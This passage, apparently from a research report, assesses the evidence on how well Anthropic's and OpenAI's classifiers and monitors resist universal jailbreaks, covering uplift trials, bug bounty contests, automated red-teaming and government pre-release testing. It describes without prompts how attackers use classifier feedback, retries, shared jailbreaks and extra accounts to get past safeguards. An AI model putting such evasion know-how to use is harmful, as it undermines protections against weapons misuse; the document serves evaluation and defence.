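A better method is to send the same attacks through all the layers in order. Sharma and colleagues did this for Anthropic's early classifiers with a random tenth of the prompts from their red-teaming program:

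| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Most of the attacks failed even on the unprotected model, probably because the red-teamers had changed the questions so much to avoid the classifiers. Refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The input classifier then stopped about six in seven of the rest, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of what remained. Each layer faced only the attacks that had passed the earlier layers, so these rates already account for any tendency of the layers to fail together.

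This is good evidence that the classifiers added much more protection than refusals did. The early system blocked far too many ordinary requests for Anthropic to release it. A later version with far fewer false positives did even better on the same prompts, but the red-teamers had not attacked that version.

Attackers can try again, so their overall chance of success is higher than the rate for a single prompt, even if that rate were accurate. At 2.4% per attempt, an attacker would need about 42 attempts on average to get one unsafe answer from ChatGPT agent, and at 1.5%, about 65 to get one from gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI might notice that many attempts and ban the account. But once the attacker finds wording that works, the next question may need far fewer attempts.

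The same problem affects calculations about long projects. Sharma and colleagues modeled building a weapon as a series of steps, with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. The chance of getting detailed answers on all ten steps of a ten-step project would then be about 0.6%. They called the model illustrative, since it assumes that success on one step has no effect on the others, which would not hold for someone with a universal jailbreak.

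### Anthropic's trial with a known jailbreak

Anthropic also tested its claim that jailbreaks weaken a model's answers. The trial involved 24 people who had backgrounds in science or engineering but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours, spread over two or three days, to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Anthropic divided them into three groups of eight:

- one group could use only internet search
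- one could also use a helpful-only model
- one could also use a model with safeguards, along with a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert red-teamer

Biosecurity specialists graded the plans against a rubric. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two groups. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-search group, with no statistically significant difference. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak had greatly weakened the model's answers, but warned against assuming the same of every jailbreak.

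The trial showed that the model could help a lot with the task and that people using the jailbreak lost much of that help. Without the helpful-only group, the jailbreak group's poor results could have meant that AI was no use for the task.

Early technical problems with the model and the tool complicate the comparison. To make up for them, Anthropic gave the jailbreak group three days, while the other groups had two. The extra day should have raised this group's scores, which makes the low scores more convincing, but the interruptions may have lowered them. Anthropic confirmed that participants could use the tool to get answers about virology.

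The finding that the jailbreak was no better than internet search is weaker, because eight people per group is very few. With groups that small, an ordinary statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). If the jailbreak had raised scores by 0.6 standard deviations, the test would have detected it only about one time in five. Even if the two groups had the same average score, the margin of error would be about one standard deviation in either direction.

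Zhang and colleagues criticized earlier uplift studies for "extremely small sample sizes", such as groups of 8 to 10 participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, accepts that long trials may have to be small but asks evaluators not to overstate the results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) makes the stricter recommendation that safety trials have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest concerning effect, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. If that effect were 0.6 standard deviations, Anthropic would have needed more than 70 people in each group.

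Anthropic labeled its results preliminary and used them as supporting evidence that jailbreaks can make answers worse. The trial is strong enough to support that claim, but it can't show that a novice with this jailbreak gained nothing. It also provides little evidence about a more skilled attacker who could improve the jailbreak.

### OpenAI's quizzes

OpenAI's trial was larger but gave people much less time. After testing its methods on experienced red-teamers without biosafety backgrounds, the company had a vendor recruit contractors who had studied engineering or a science other than biology. They spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes with 10 to 15 long-answer questions each. They could use search engines but no language model for one quiz, and the agent with its safeguards on for the other.

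One quiz was about anthrax and the other about abrin, a plant toxin. OpenAI published the average scores with 95% confidence intervals:

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

People with the agent scored 5.8 points higher on the abrin quiz and 0.9 points lower on the anthrax quiz. If the groups are treated as separate samples, the margins of error range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 15 on abrin, and from a loss of 13 to a gain of 11 on anthrax. A gain of 15 points would have raised the average abrin score by about a third.

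OpenAI designed the trial to detect a "large effect", which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person with the agent would score higher than about 73% of people without it, a gain of roughly 13 to 16 points on these quizzes. The usual rule of thumb in statistics calls an effect of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so OpenAI's threshold was not extreme, but the trial could still miss many smaller effects that could matter.

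OpenAI then tested whether the agent's effect was greater than 0.6 and found no significant result for abrin (p = 0.95) or anthrax (p = 0.99). A non-significant result usually doesn't show that an effect is absent, because a small trial can easily miss one. But p-values this close to 1 mean that the measured effects were well below 0.6. If OpenAI had tested whether the effects were smaller than 0.6, the p-values would have been about 0.05 and 0.01. The data therefore support fairly well OpenAI's conclusion that the agent did not have a large effect in this setting.

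They do not rule out smaller effects. With groups of this size, an ordinary statistical test would have less than a 40% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The abrin result was about 0.26. An effect of this size can matter if only the best-performing novices are dangerous. If 5% of novices know enough to carry out some step and scores follow a bell curve, raising everyone's score by 0.3 standard deviations would increase that share to about 9%.

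Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not include a group with a helpful-only model. The safeguards may have prevented the agent from helping, but an unrestricted agent might not have helped much in an hour either. The trial therefore provides evidence about what novices could get from the product, but little about how much the safeguards contributed.

OpenAI first described the trial as "some additional reassurance" and an imperfect stand-in for real conditions. Later in the same document, it made the stronger claim that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". The GPT-5 system card repeats that wording, although the participants used ChatGPT agent, not GPT-5.

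The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study gained much more from AI, but they had far more time and could use several models. They also seemed to have little trouble with safeguards, as 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting around them. This evidence is limited because a language model looked for signs of difficulty in what participants wrote, and people who had trouble may not have mentioned it. Few participants used Claude Opus 4, so the figure mostly describes models with older safeguards. The difference between the two studies could come from the safeguards, the extra time or the questions, and neither study can separate these explanations.

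## Public challenges and bounties for universal jailbreaks

Tests on stored prompts measure how well the filters stop existing attacks. To find new ones, both companies offered money to anyone who could produce a universal jailbreak under contest rules.

### How the contests work

The organizer chooses a fixed list of questions that the model should not answer, and entrants try to get answers to all of them. To win the main prize, an entrant has to use the same strategy for every question.

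The organizer also has to decide what counts as an answer, because a jailbroken model may seem to cooperate but leave out everything useful. Anthropic built a rubric for each question by putting it to a helpful-only model several times and listing the details that kept coming up. A language model then counted how many of those details an entrant's answer contained. In Anthropic's first contest, an answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer.

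The difficulty also depends on how strictly the organizer interprets "one strategy". HackerOne ran the contests with Anthropic, and its *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* refers to bypassing the defenses consistently with "a single input". In practice, Anthropic let entrants make small changes between questions. OpenAI asked for a single prompt.

### The invited program

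In 2024, Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers the company had not yet released. About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405 of them, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment, but only about 183 actively participated. They had two months to try to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons.

Sharma and colleagues put the total effort at more than 3,000 hours, the low end of their estimate. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated these figures with participants' self-reported hours, so even the low figure could be too high.

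Nobody won the full prize. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers, although nine contained such answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. Anthropic still paid $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes, because payments rose with the number of questions answered.

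One report did seem to contain answers to all ten. Anthropic then found that a software error had let entrants see some text after the output classifier flagged it, and did not count the report because the classifier itself had worked. Such an error would still let a real attacker see flagged text. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it recognizes jailbreaks caused by such failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

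The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which gave it an advantage no commercial product could have. But the grading made it look weaker than it was. Some of the highest-scoring answers earned points for their length, and Sharma and colleagues thought many of them were much less useful than their scores suggested.

The choice of questions also affected the result. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and only four contained an answer to the hardest, so a contest with ten easy questions might have had a winner.

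The programmer Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. Anthropic's rule is a better test of the risk from a novice than from a trained person who is missing only a few answers. The company did publish the partial results, so readers can judge them.

### The public challenge

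From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by newer classifiers. This contest had eight questions, all about chemical weapons, and entrants had to pass them in order. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

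No entrant passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four did so in the last two days, out of 339 who had passed the first question. Sharma and colleagues judged that one of the four, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. They considered another entry borderline because its author had to supply parts of the last answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. They judged that the remaining two were not universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total, $25,000 more than it had promised.

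According to Anthropic, each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even with a nearly complete jailbreak, entrants who had passed seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. If every new question took three hours, an attacker with 40 questions would need 120 hours.

The success rate of 4 in 339, or 1.2%, may overstate how hard the system is to beat. The 339 entrants spent about 3,700 hours in total, or 11 hours each on average, and nobody won in less than 33, so most people stopped long before they had put in as much work as the winners. The rate therefore depends on persistence as well as skill, and someone planning a weapon might be more persistent than a person trying a public demo. The 50-hour average may understate the difficulty, because it leaves out anyone who would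 have succeeded after the week was over.

Two features of the contest helped the entrants. The grader told them quickly whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to test it in a laboratory to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and patch weaknesses. Grading mistakes made little difference, since Anthropic estimated that regrading would have changed the results of only 0.26% of submissions.

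Anthropic also used the contest as evidence that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Across the eight questions, the answers that passed earned about 69% as many rubric points as those of a helpful-only model. This is weak evidence because, as Anthropic acknowledged, entrants moved on as soon as they passed. On six of the eight questions, the average passing answer was within 0.2 points of the pass mark. On another, the jailbroken answers outscored the helpful-only ones, 4.8 to 4.4. The scores mostly reflect where Anthropic set the pass mark and don't show how good the answers could have become if entrants had kept going.

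Neither contest tested the biology classifiers that Anthropic later put on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic warned that these smaller, less strict classifiers might be less robust than the contest results implied. It also expected jailbreakers to get better at attacking classifiers, which were still unusual in early 2025.

### The bounty on the release filters

Anthropic held a third contest, which ran until 18 May, four days before it released Claude Opus 4. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak against an updated version of the classifiers, which protected the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet during the contest. Anthropic's safeguards report gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000, with larger payments for jailbreaks that work on more questions and produce better answers.

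This contest is the most relevant to the released system, but Anthropic published much less about it. It reported that the bounty and its other red-teaming had found "several" ways to extract dangerous information. Most of the resulting answers were badly degraded, though Anthropic said "this has varied". It called a small number of the jailbreaks potentially effective and had fixes available for all of them. It did not publish how many people took part, how long they worked or how much it paid them.

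These results show that outsiders or Anthropic's own testers could find weaknesses in the near-final filters. Without knowing how many hours they spent, it is impossible to tell whether finding a weakness had become harder since February.

On the day of the release, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports from people who had found universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on social media or other public sites. Anthropic planned to run its offline monitors on the bounty traffic too. This is a useful test of the monitors because the company knows that these users are attacking the system.

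### OpenAI's challenges

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened for applications on 17 July, the day ChatGPT agent came out. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first entrant to find a single prompt that, in a new chat, would get the agent to answer all ten of its biological and chemical questions. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several different prompts, and said it might pay smaller amounts for partial success.

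OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept almost the same rules for the next model, but also required the jailbreak to work "without prompting moderation". That makes the contest harder but more realistic, since an attacker who triggers OpenAI's checks may lose their account.

Testing started 12 days after launch in the ChatGPT agent contest and 40 days after launch in the GPT-5 contest, so the results could help OpenAI repair its safeguards but could not affect its decisions to release the models.

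In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions from ten to five and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. If the questions are as hard as before and the results are independent, a jailbreak with an 80% chance of working on each question would have about an 11% chance of answering all ten but a 33% chance of answering all five.

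That July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private program, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5 until testing of that model ended on 27 July.

| Contest | System attacked | Questions | Top reward | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Prototype classifiers | 10 | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak, $95,000 paid |
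| Anthropic, February 2025 | Chemistry classifiers | 8 | $20,000 | One universal jailbreak, $55,000 paid |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Near-final classifiers | Not given | $25,000 or $26,000 | Several jailbreaks, no figures |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | None |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | None |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 5 | $25,000, then $50,000 | None |
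| OpenAI, from July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Not given | $50,000 | None |

OpenAI has not announced a winner of its contests, published any results from them, or said that the prizes went unclaimed. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several other kinds of attack on the safeguards in detail but gives no results from the biology bounties.

### What an unclaimed prize can show

If nobody won OpenAI's prizes, how strongly that would suggest the safeguards work depends on how many people tried and for how long. If 183 people attack a system and all fail, as in Anthropic's invited program, each similar attacker's chance of success could still be as high as 1.6% at 95% confidence, or up to 16 successes among 1,000 attackers. If only 20 people tried and all failed, the chance could be as high as 14% each. OpenAI has not published how many people it admitted.

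Luck could also explain why Anthropic's invited program found no universal jailbreak. The public challenge produced one in about 3,700 hours. If that were the true average rate, 4,720 hours of work would still have about a 28% chance of producing none. The invited program's result is therefore only modest evidence that the prototype was stronger than the system that one team broke in February.

OpenAI admits only people it has vetted to its private contests. This keeps dangerous questions and answers away from strangers, but it may exclude some of the best attackers, including people who prefer to stay anonymous or have no professional record. People OpenAI rejects have few other ways to get paid for a jailbreak. Its separate public program, the *Safety bug bounty*, excludes jailbreaks and refers researchers to the private contests.

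Entrants must also sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications. It is sensible to keep a working jailbreak secret, but the agreement also prevents winners from announcing that they won, so a lack of announcements is not evidence that nobody has. OpenAI could publish the number of entrants, the hours they spent and their best scores without helping an attacker, as Anthropic did for its first two contests.

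*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar complaint about OpenAI's public safety bounty, where payouts had been low. It said the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but that too few people might know about the program, or OpenAI might be strict about what it paid for. It also noted that outsiders could not check because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts. The same explanations could apply to an unclaimed biology prize.

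OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. A contest can measure that effort only if the organizer publishes how much work the entrants did.

### Whether the rewards are high enough

A bounty is meant to make reporting a jailbreak more attractive than keeping or selling it. Anthropic calculated that its maximum bounty of $26,000 would pay a skilled red-teamer $520 an hour if finding a high-quality universal jailbreak took about 50 hours, the average from the public challenge.

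That rate assumes the person is certain to succeed. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of finding the jailbreak in 50 hours could expect $52 an hour. The earlier contests paid less on average, about $20 per estimated hour of work in Anthropic's invited program and about $15 in the public challenge. The four winners of the public challenge earned roughly $275 an hour, and the other participants earned nothing.

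Another drawback for entrants was that OpenAI's 2025 rules gave the main prize only to the first universal jailbreak. Someone who found a different one later might get little or nothing, although OpenAI would need to fix that one too. Anthropic based its payments on the quality of each report, which gives people more reason to keep looking.

A bounty with low average pay can still be useful, since some people enter for the challenge, for the reputation or out of concern about the danger. But when pay is low, a failed contest may reflect a lack of effort. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that their entrants might have found stronger attacks with a larger incentive.

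A bounty program also has to compete with other buyers. It pays for a jailbreak once, but a criminal can sell the same jailbreak to several customers and could then claim the bounty too. Anthropic planned to have its outside investigators look for such sales, and to consider raising its rewards if universal jailbreaks were worth more than it was paying. It has not published any black-market prices.

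Someone prepared to spend months on a jailbreak in order to make a weapon would not give up the project for $26,000. Anthropic instead counts on other people finding and reporting the same weakness first, but contests with fixed rules and questions may lead them to different weaknesses than a real weapons project would.

### Automated attackers

By 2026, people were no longer the strongest attackers in Anthropic's contests. In October, the company reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a page where it tracks its safety goals, that it had met its goal of building an internal red-teaming system that could find more than its bounties did.

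Anthropic compared the automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers from 20 April to 11 September 2026. Both used the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, giving 24 combinations. The automated system did better than the best human entry on 23 of them and equally well on the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

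This is a strong result because the best entry for each combination could come from a different person, so the system had to match the best of the whole field every time. It improved on 23 of the 24 best human entries within two days, which means nearly all of those entries fell short of what a capable attacker could achieve. An unclaimed prize in a human contest is therefore less reassuring than it was before.

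The speed advantage may be smaller than it looks, because a bounty can stay open for months while each entrant works on it for only a few evenings. The winners of the 2025 public challenge needed about 50 hours of work, which is also roughly two days. Anthropic did not publish how much computing power the system used or whether it had inside information about the classifiers.

Anthropic also left out the scores, so the comparison doesn't show how robust the classifiers were. The automated system may have produced complete answers, or only somewhat better fragments than the human entrants did. Because Anthropic compared the results one question at a time, it is unclear whether any single strategy worked on all eight questions. Anthropic plans to publish a longer account.

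The result is less informative about the models of 2025. Some entrants in Anthropic's first contest already used other language models to develop their attacks, but those models were much weaker. Skilled people may well have been the most serious threat at the time.

OpenAI has also automated much of its search for universal jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, it used computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. The best jailbreak it found had a 10% success rate on cybersecurity tasks, which fell to zero after further repairs. OpenAI published no such figure for biology.

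Attackers can automate their search too, but developers have an advantage because they can attack their own systems as often as they like. Entrants in the February 2025 challenge averaged nearly 900 exchanges each with the model, and an outsider who sends that many suspicious requests risks losing their account.

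## Hired experts and government testers before launch

Before launch, both companies also had outside experts attack their protections and gave early access to two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI published figures for most of its testing campaigns, but Anthropic published hardly any figures.

| Model | Testers | Time | Result |
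|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 16 experts with biosafety-related doctorates | Not given | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk threshold |
| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial weaknesses |
| ChatGPT agent | UK AI Security Institute | Four rounds, hours not given | Seven universal attacks |
| GPT-5 | 19 people with biology doctorates | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 reports, 3 of practical use |
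| GPT-5 | Participants in Gray Swan's arena | Not given | 277 successes in 28,367 attempts |
| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | Partial weaknesses and a possible full bypass with poor answers |
| GPT-5 | UK AI Security Institute | Not given | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which passed every layer |

### ChatGPT agent

The 16 experts belonged to OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside specialists, and had all attacked the company's earlier reasoning models. They used the product's web interface before launch, with the model's safety training and early versions of the filters in place. Each chose a rubric based on one of the routes to a weapon that OpenAI had identified and tried to score as many points as possible.

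The experts made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe. They flagged another 69 as safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model seemed too cautious. A submission could combine several conversations, so the campaign could also show whether someone can collect dangerous information piece by piece. The campaign could have provided better evidence on that risk than OpenAI's one-hour novice quizzes, but OpenAI did not report how many submissions combined conversations or how those submissions scored.

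Sixteen submissions scored above OpenAI's threshold for biological risk. Before launch, the company either fixed the weakness behind each one or decided after a manual review that its rules allowed the content. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 16 exposed failures in its protections and how many scored as dangerous on the rubric but were allowed under its rules.

FAR.AI found three weaknesses, each of which let it get past some of the safeguard layers but not all. It concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. But a team could easily miss a full jailbreak in 40 hours of testing, since the winners of Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 needed 50 hours on average to beat a different system.

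The UK institute was much more successful at breaking the safeguards. It began in May with o3 and an older version of the filters, using questions that OpenAI supplied. Over four rounds, the institute's testers found attacks, OpenAI patched them, and the testers tried again. They found seven universal attacks, all of which also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI patched all seven, but when it published the system card, it had not yet shared the updated system with the institute for further testing, so nobody outside the company had confirmed that the final patches worked. OpenAI also did not report how many attacks the institute found in each round. A falling number would have been evidence that the system was getting harder to attack.

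CAISI also had early access to OpenAI's prototype safeguards, but the results OpenAI later described were about computer security. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that could let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

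### GPT-5

OpenAI reported in its system card that more than 400 outside testers and experts had spent over 5,000 hours on gpt-5-thinking, including work on dangers other than biological misuse, such as planning violent attacks. In September, OpenAI gave the same figure for tests of its biological safeguards alone. The system card's broader description is more believable because the biology campaigns with published hours total only about 460 hours, although several others had no published hours.

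These campaigns mattered because OpenAI had reused ChatGPT agent's filters without repeating its own tests of them. Two campaigns compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 while a prototype of the monitor was running. In the first, people with doctorates or working toward them judged gpt-5-thinking safer in 60% of comparisons, with a margin of error of about seven points. In the second, testers tried to get the highest possible scores on ten weapons-related rubrics. The two models' scores were similar, although o3 often revealed slightly more. The new model was therefore only a little safer than o3, which OpenAI had released without the High label.

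For the third campaign, OpenAI hired 19 people with biology doctorates to look for jailbreaks in the API. About half had a lot of experience jailbreaking OpenAI's models, and the others had backgrounds in computational biology. Each worked about 20 hours and shared discoveries with the others in a chat channel, much as jailbreakers do on public forums.

Most of their 46 reports contained some forbidden information, but OpenAI considered only three specific enough to be of practical use in developing a weapon, and said the monitor would have blocked all three. This is encouraging, but blocking an attack that has already been written is easier than stopping an attacker who can change it and try again.

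The result also does not rule out that a patient attacker could succeed. If nobody produced a useful answer that could pass the monitor in 380 hours, the average time needed could still be as low as 127 hours, at 95% confidence. That is about 16 eight-hour days, which someone planning a project of several months could set aside.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs an online arena where people attack AI models. Its participants succeeded in 0.98% of their attempts on the ten rubrics. OpenAI sorted their 277 reports into six types and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of these 60, and OpenAI judged that the other two had been wrongly graded as successful jailbreaks.

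OpenAI published no such check of the other 217 reports. If it chose the 60 it checked at random, about a dozen of the 277 could still have beaten the monitor without appearing in that sample. Even then, about 0.04% of all attempts would have succeeded. That is far below the 1.5% suggested by multiplying OpenAI's results for the separate layers, but Gray Swan's participants had to get a detailed answer to succeed, while the 1.5% includes any unsafe answer.

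The system also blocked participants once every four messages on average. If each attempt was a single message, they triggered about 26 blocks for every success. A real attacker would find it hard to trigger that many blocks without attracting attention.

FAR.AI had twice as many hours to test GPT-5 as it had for ChatGPT agent. It found several partial weaknesses and a possible way past the whole monitoring system, though using it made the model's answers much worse. It did not find a jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards and still produced good answers. One general technique could have extracted some information, but OpenAI expected its use to trigger action against the account.

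FAR.AI thought the monitor and some of the model's refusals had improved on earlier systems, but pointed out parts that were still brittle. OpenAI was working on some of these weaknesses and planned to strengthen the system after launch. For anything it had not fixed, OpenAI referred readers to its list of remaining risks. That list covers broad problems, such as disagreement over dual-use research, and readers can't match it to FAR.AI's findings.

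Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also tested the model for several weeks with more than 70 of its own experts and almost a million automated conversations. It found that simple jailbreaks rarely worked and that tailored ones occasionally worked after a lot of effort. The tests covered 18 kinds of harm, and OpenAI published no separate result for biology.

The UK institute again found the most serious problem. Several of its jailbreaks overcame the model's refusals without making the answers worse, but the monitor flagged the results. One jailbreak got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it on the day it released GPT-5 and published the system card.

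OpenAI argued that anyone developing this jailbreak would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account. That is a good reason to think few people would find it. It is much less reassuring if the inventor shares the finished jailbreak, because the recipient can skip the failed attempts that would have set off the flags. In September, OpenAI described several kinds of fixes it had made after the institute's work, but did not say whether they included a fix for this jailbreak.

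### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's public documents from May 2025 contain very little about outside tests of the safeguards around Claude Opus 4. Anthropic mentioned in its safeguards report that "external partners" had recently tested the near-final system, but did not name them or say how many hours they spent. In its longer account of the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic listed red-teaming before deployment as evidence that it had met the standard, but did not describe the campaigns. It said the most about the bounty contest, though it published few figures for that either.

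In September, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) added that both institutes had tested several versions of the classifiers before release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.1. They kept testing after the releases and were in daily contact with Anthropic at critical times.

The testers found several universal jailbreaks. One exposed such a basic weakness that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just patching that attack. The testers also built a system that improves attacks automatically and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and was still using the last jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published the statement.

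Anthropic did not date these findings or say which were made before a launch, so readers cannot tell how many universal jailbreaks the institutes had found by 22 May, or whether the restructured safeguards were ready for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also did not publish the number of attacks, the hours the testers spent or the level of detail in the jailbroken answers.

OpenAI's figures are incomplete, but readers can use them to estimate success rates and the effort behind them, which they can't do for Anthropic's outside testing. The detailed results from Anthropic's first two jailbreak contests don't help, because those contests tested earlier classifiers.

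### How access helps a tester

The government testers had several advantages over an ordinary attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI each described what they had provided:

| Access | Who provided it | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's reasoning or the classifiers' scores | OpenAI gave the reasoning, Anthropic the scores | Shows how close a failed attempt came |
| Versions with some protections switched off | Both | Lets testers defeat one layer at a time |
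| Helpful-only models | Both | Shows how good an answer would be without safeguards |
| Internal rules about dangerous content | Both | Shows what the filters should block |
| No account bans | OpenAI | Lets testers fail as often as they like |

Testers' biggest advantage over outside attackers may be feedback on failed attempts. Someone guessing a four-digit lock code may need 10,000 tries if they learn only whether the lock has opened, but 40 would be enough if it clicked at each correct digit. An outsider attacking GPT-5 mostly learns that the system has blocked a message, while a tester who can read the monitor's reasoning also learns why and can change the part of the attack that triggered the block.

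OpenAI used this point to argue that a malicious user would find it much harder to make some of the UK institute's discoveries. According to OpenAI, the institute agreed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Toward the end of the most intensive work, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many flags.

The institute's findings therefore probably overstate how easily an outsider could break the system. But special access only helps people find a jailbreak, and someone who already has one may not need that access. The protections also have to withstand attackers who make up for poor information with more time, extra accounts or automated tools.

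OpenAI had some evidence that its staff would notice such attackers. It sent everyone who attacked ChatGPT agent during a two-day period to human reviewers, who banned their accounts. But these people were attacking the product as a job, and a careful user would send far fewer suspicious messages.

Access can also make a failed attack more informative. If the institute's testers, who could see inside the monitor, had found nothing, that would have been stronger evidence that the safeguards worked than an unclaimed prize. But they found universal attacks on the safeguards of all three releases, while FAR.AI found no complete jailbreak of OpenAI's systems that preserved the quality of the answers. The institute's greater access may explain the difference, but it also had months to work with OpenAI, while FAR.AI had one or two weeks for each model.

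### How many hours an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long.

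The large increase, from 10 minutes to seven hours, partly reflects a difference between the two attacks. For the first model, the expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The seven hours for the second model included the time needed to invent a new and complex attack. This is still progress for defenders, because an amateur can copy a public jailbreak but would need far longer than an expert to invent one.

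Protection also varied greatly between systems and subjects. The UK AI Security Institute gave these examples of the time an expert needed to find a strong universal jailbreak:

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, on the same model | 10 minutes for a subject other than biology | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Type of access | 20 minutes for a model with public weights | 5 hours for a well-defended hosted model |

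Jailbreaking one recent model in biology took only 30 minutes, while a recent model from another developer took about ten times as long. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, even on well-protected subjects.

The institute attributed these differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their safeguards. In data from a separate public contest, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, also concluded in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a more capable model does not automatically become harder to misuse.

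These results support the companies' claim that stronger safeguards make jailbreaks harder to find. They also weaken Anthropic's argument that jailbreaks which get past the classifiers usually make the model's answers worse. The UK AI Security Institute reported that the forbidden information it extracted with universal jailbreaks was almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide, so expert attackers can evidently avoid much of that loss in quality.

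Seven hours is also very little compared with a weapons project that takes months. However, the institute's figures measure only expert time, so they don't show how long a novice would need.

### What readers can check

Nearly all the detailed results for the three releases come from the companies that sold the models. OpenAI decided which reports were useful in practice and which of Gray Swan's successes were grading errors. It also supplied questions for the UK institute's tests, so if it had overlooked a dangerous kind of request, those tests could have missed it too.

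The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but refers readers to the companies' statements for the findings. The announcement from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, does the same. The UK institute also published figures on expert hours without naming the models, so the figures don't show how long Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5 withstood the experts' attacks.

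Contracts can restrict hired testers even more. A tester bound to secrecy, as entrants in OpenAI's bounties are, could not publicly dispute the company's summary or add a result it left out. Testers who hope for more work from the company also have a reason not to do either.

The government tests were also voluntary, so a company could end them or leave out a model. Anthropic later left Claude Mythos 5.1 out of the UK institute's pre-release testing and made it available to selected American organizations first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute was to receive the model afterward, too late for its findings to change the safeguards before release.

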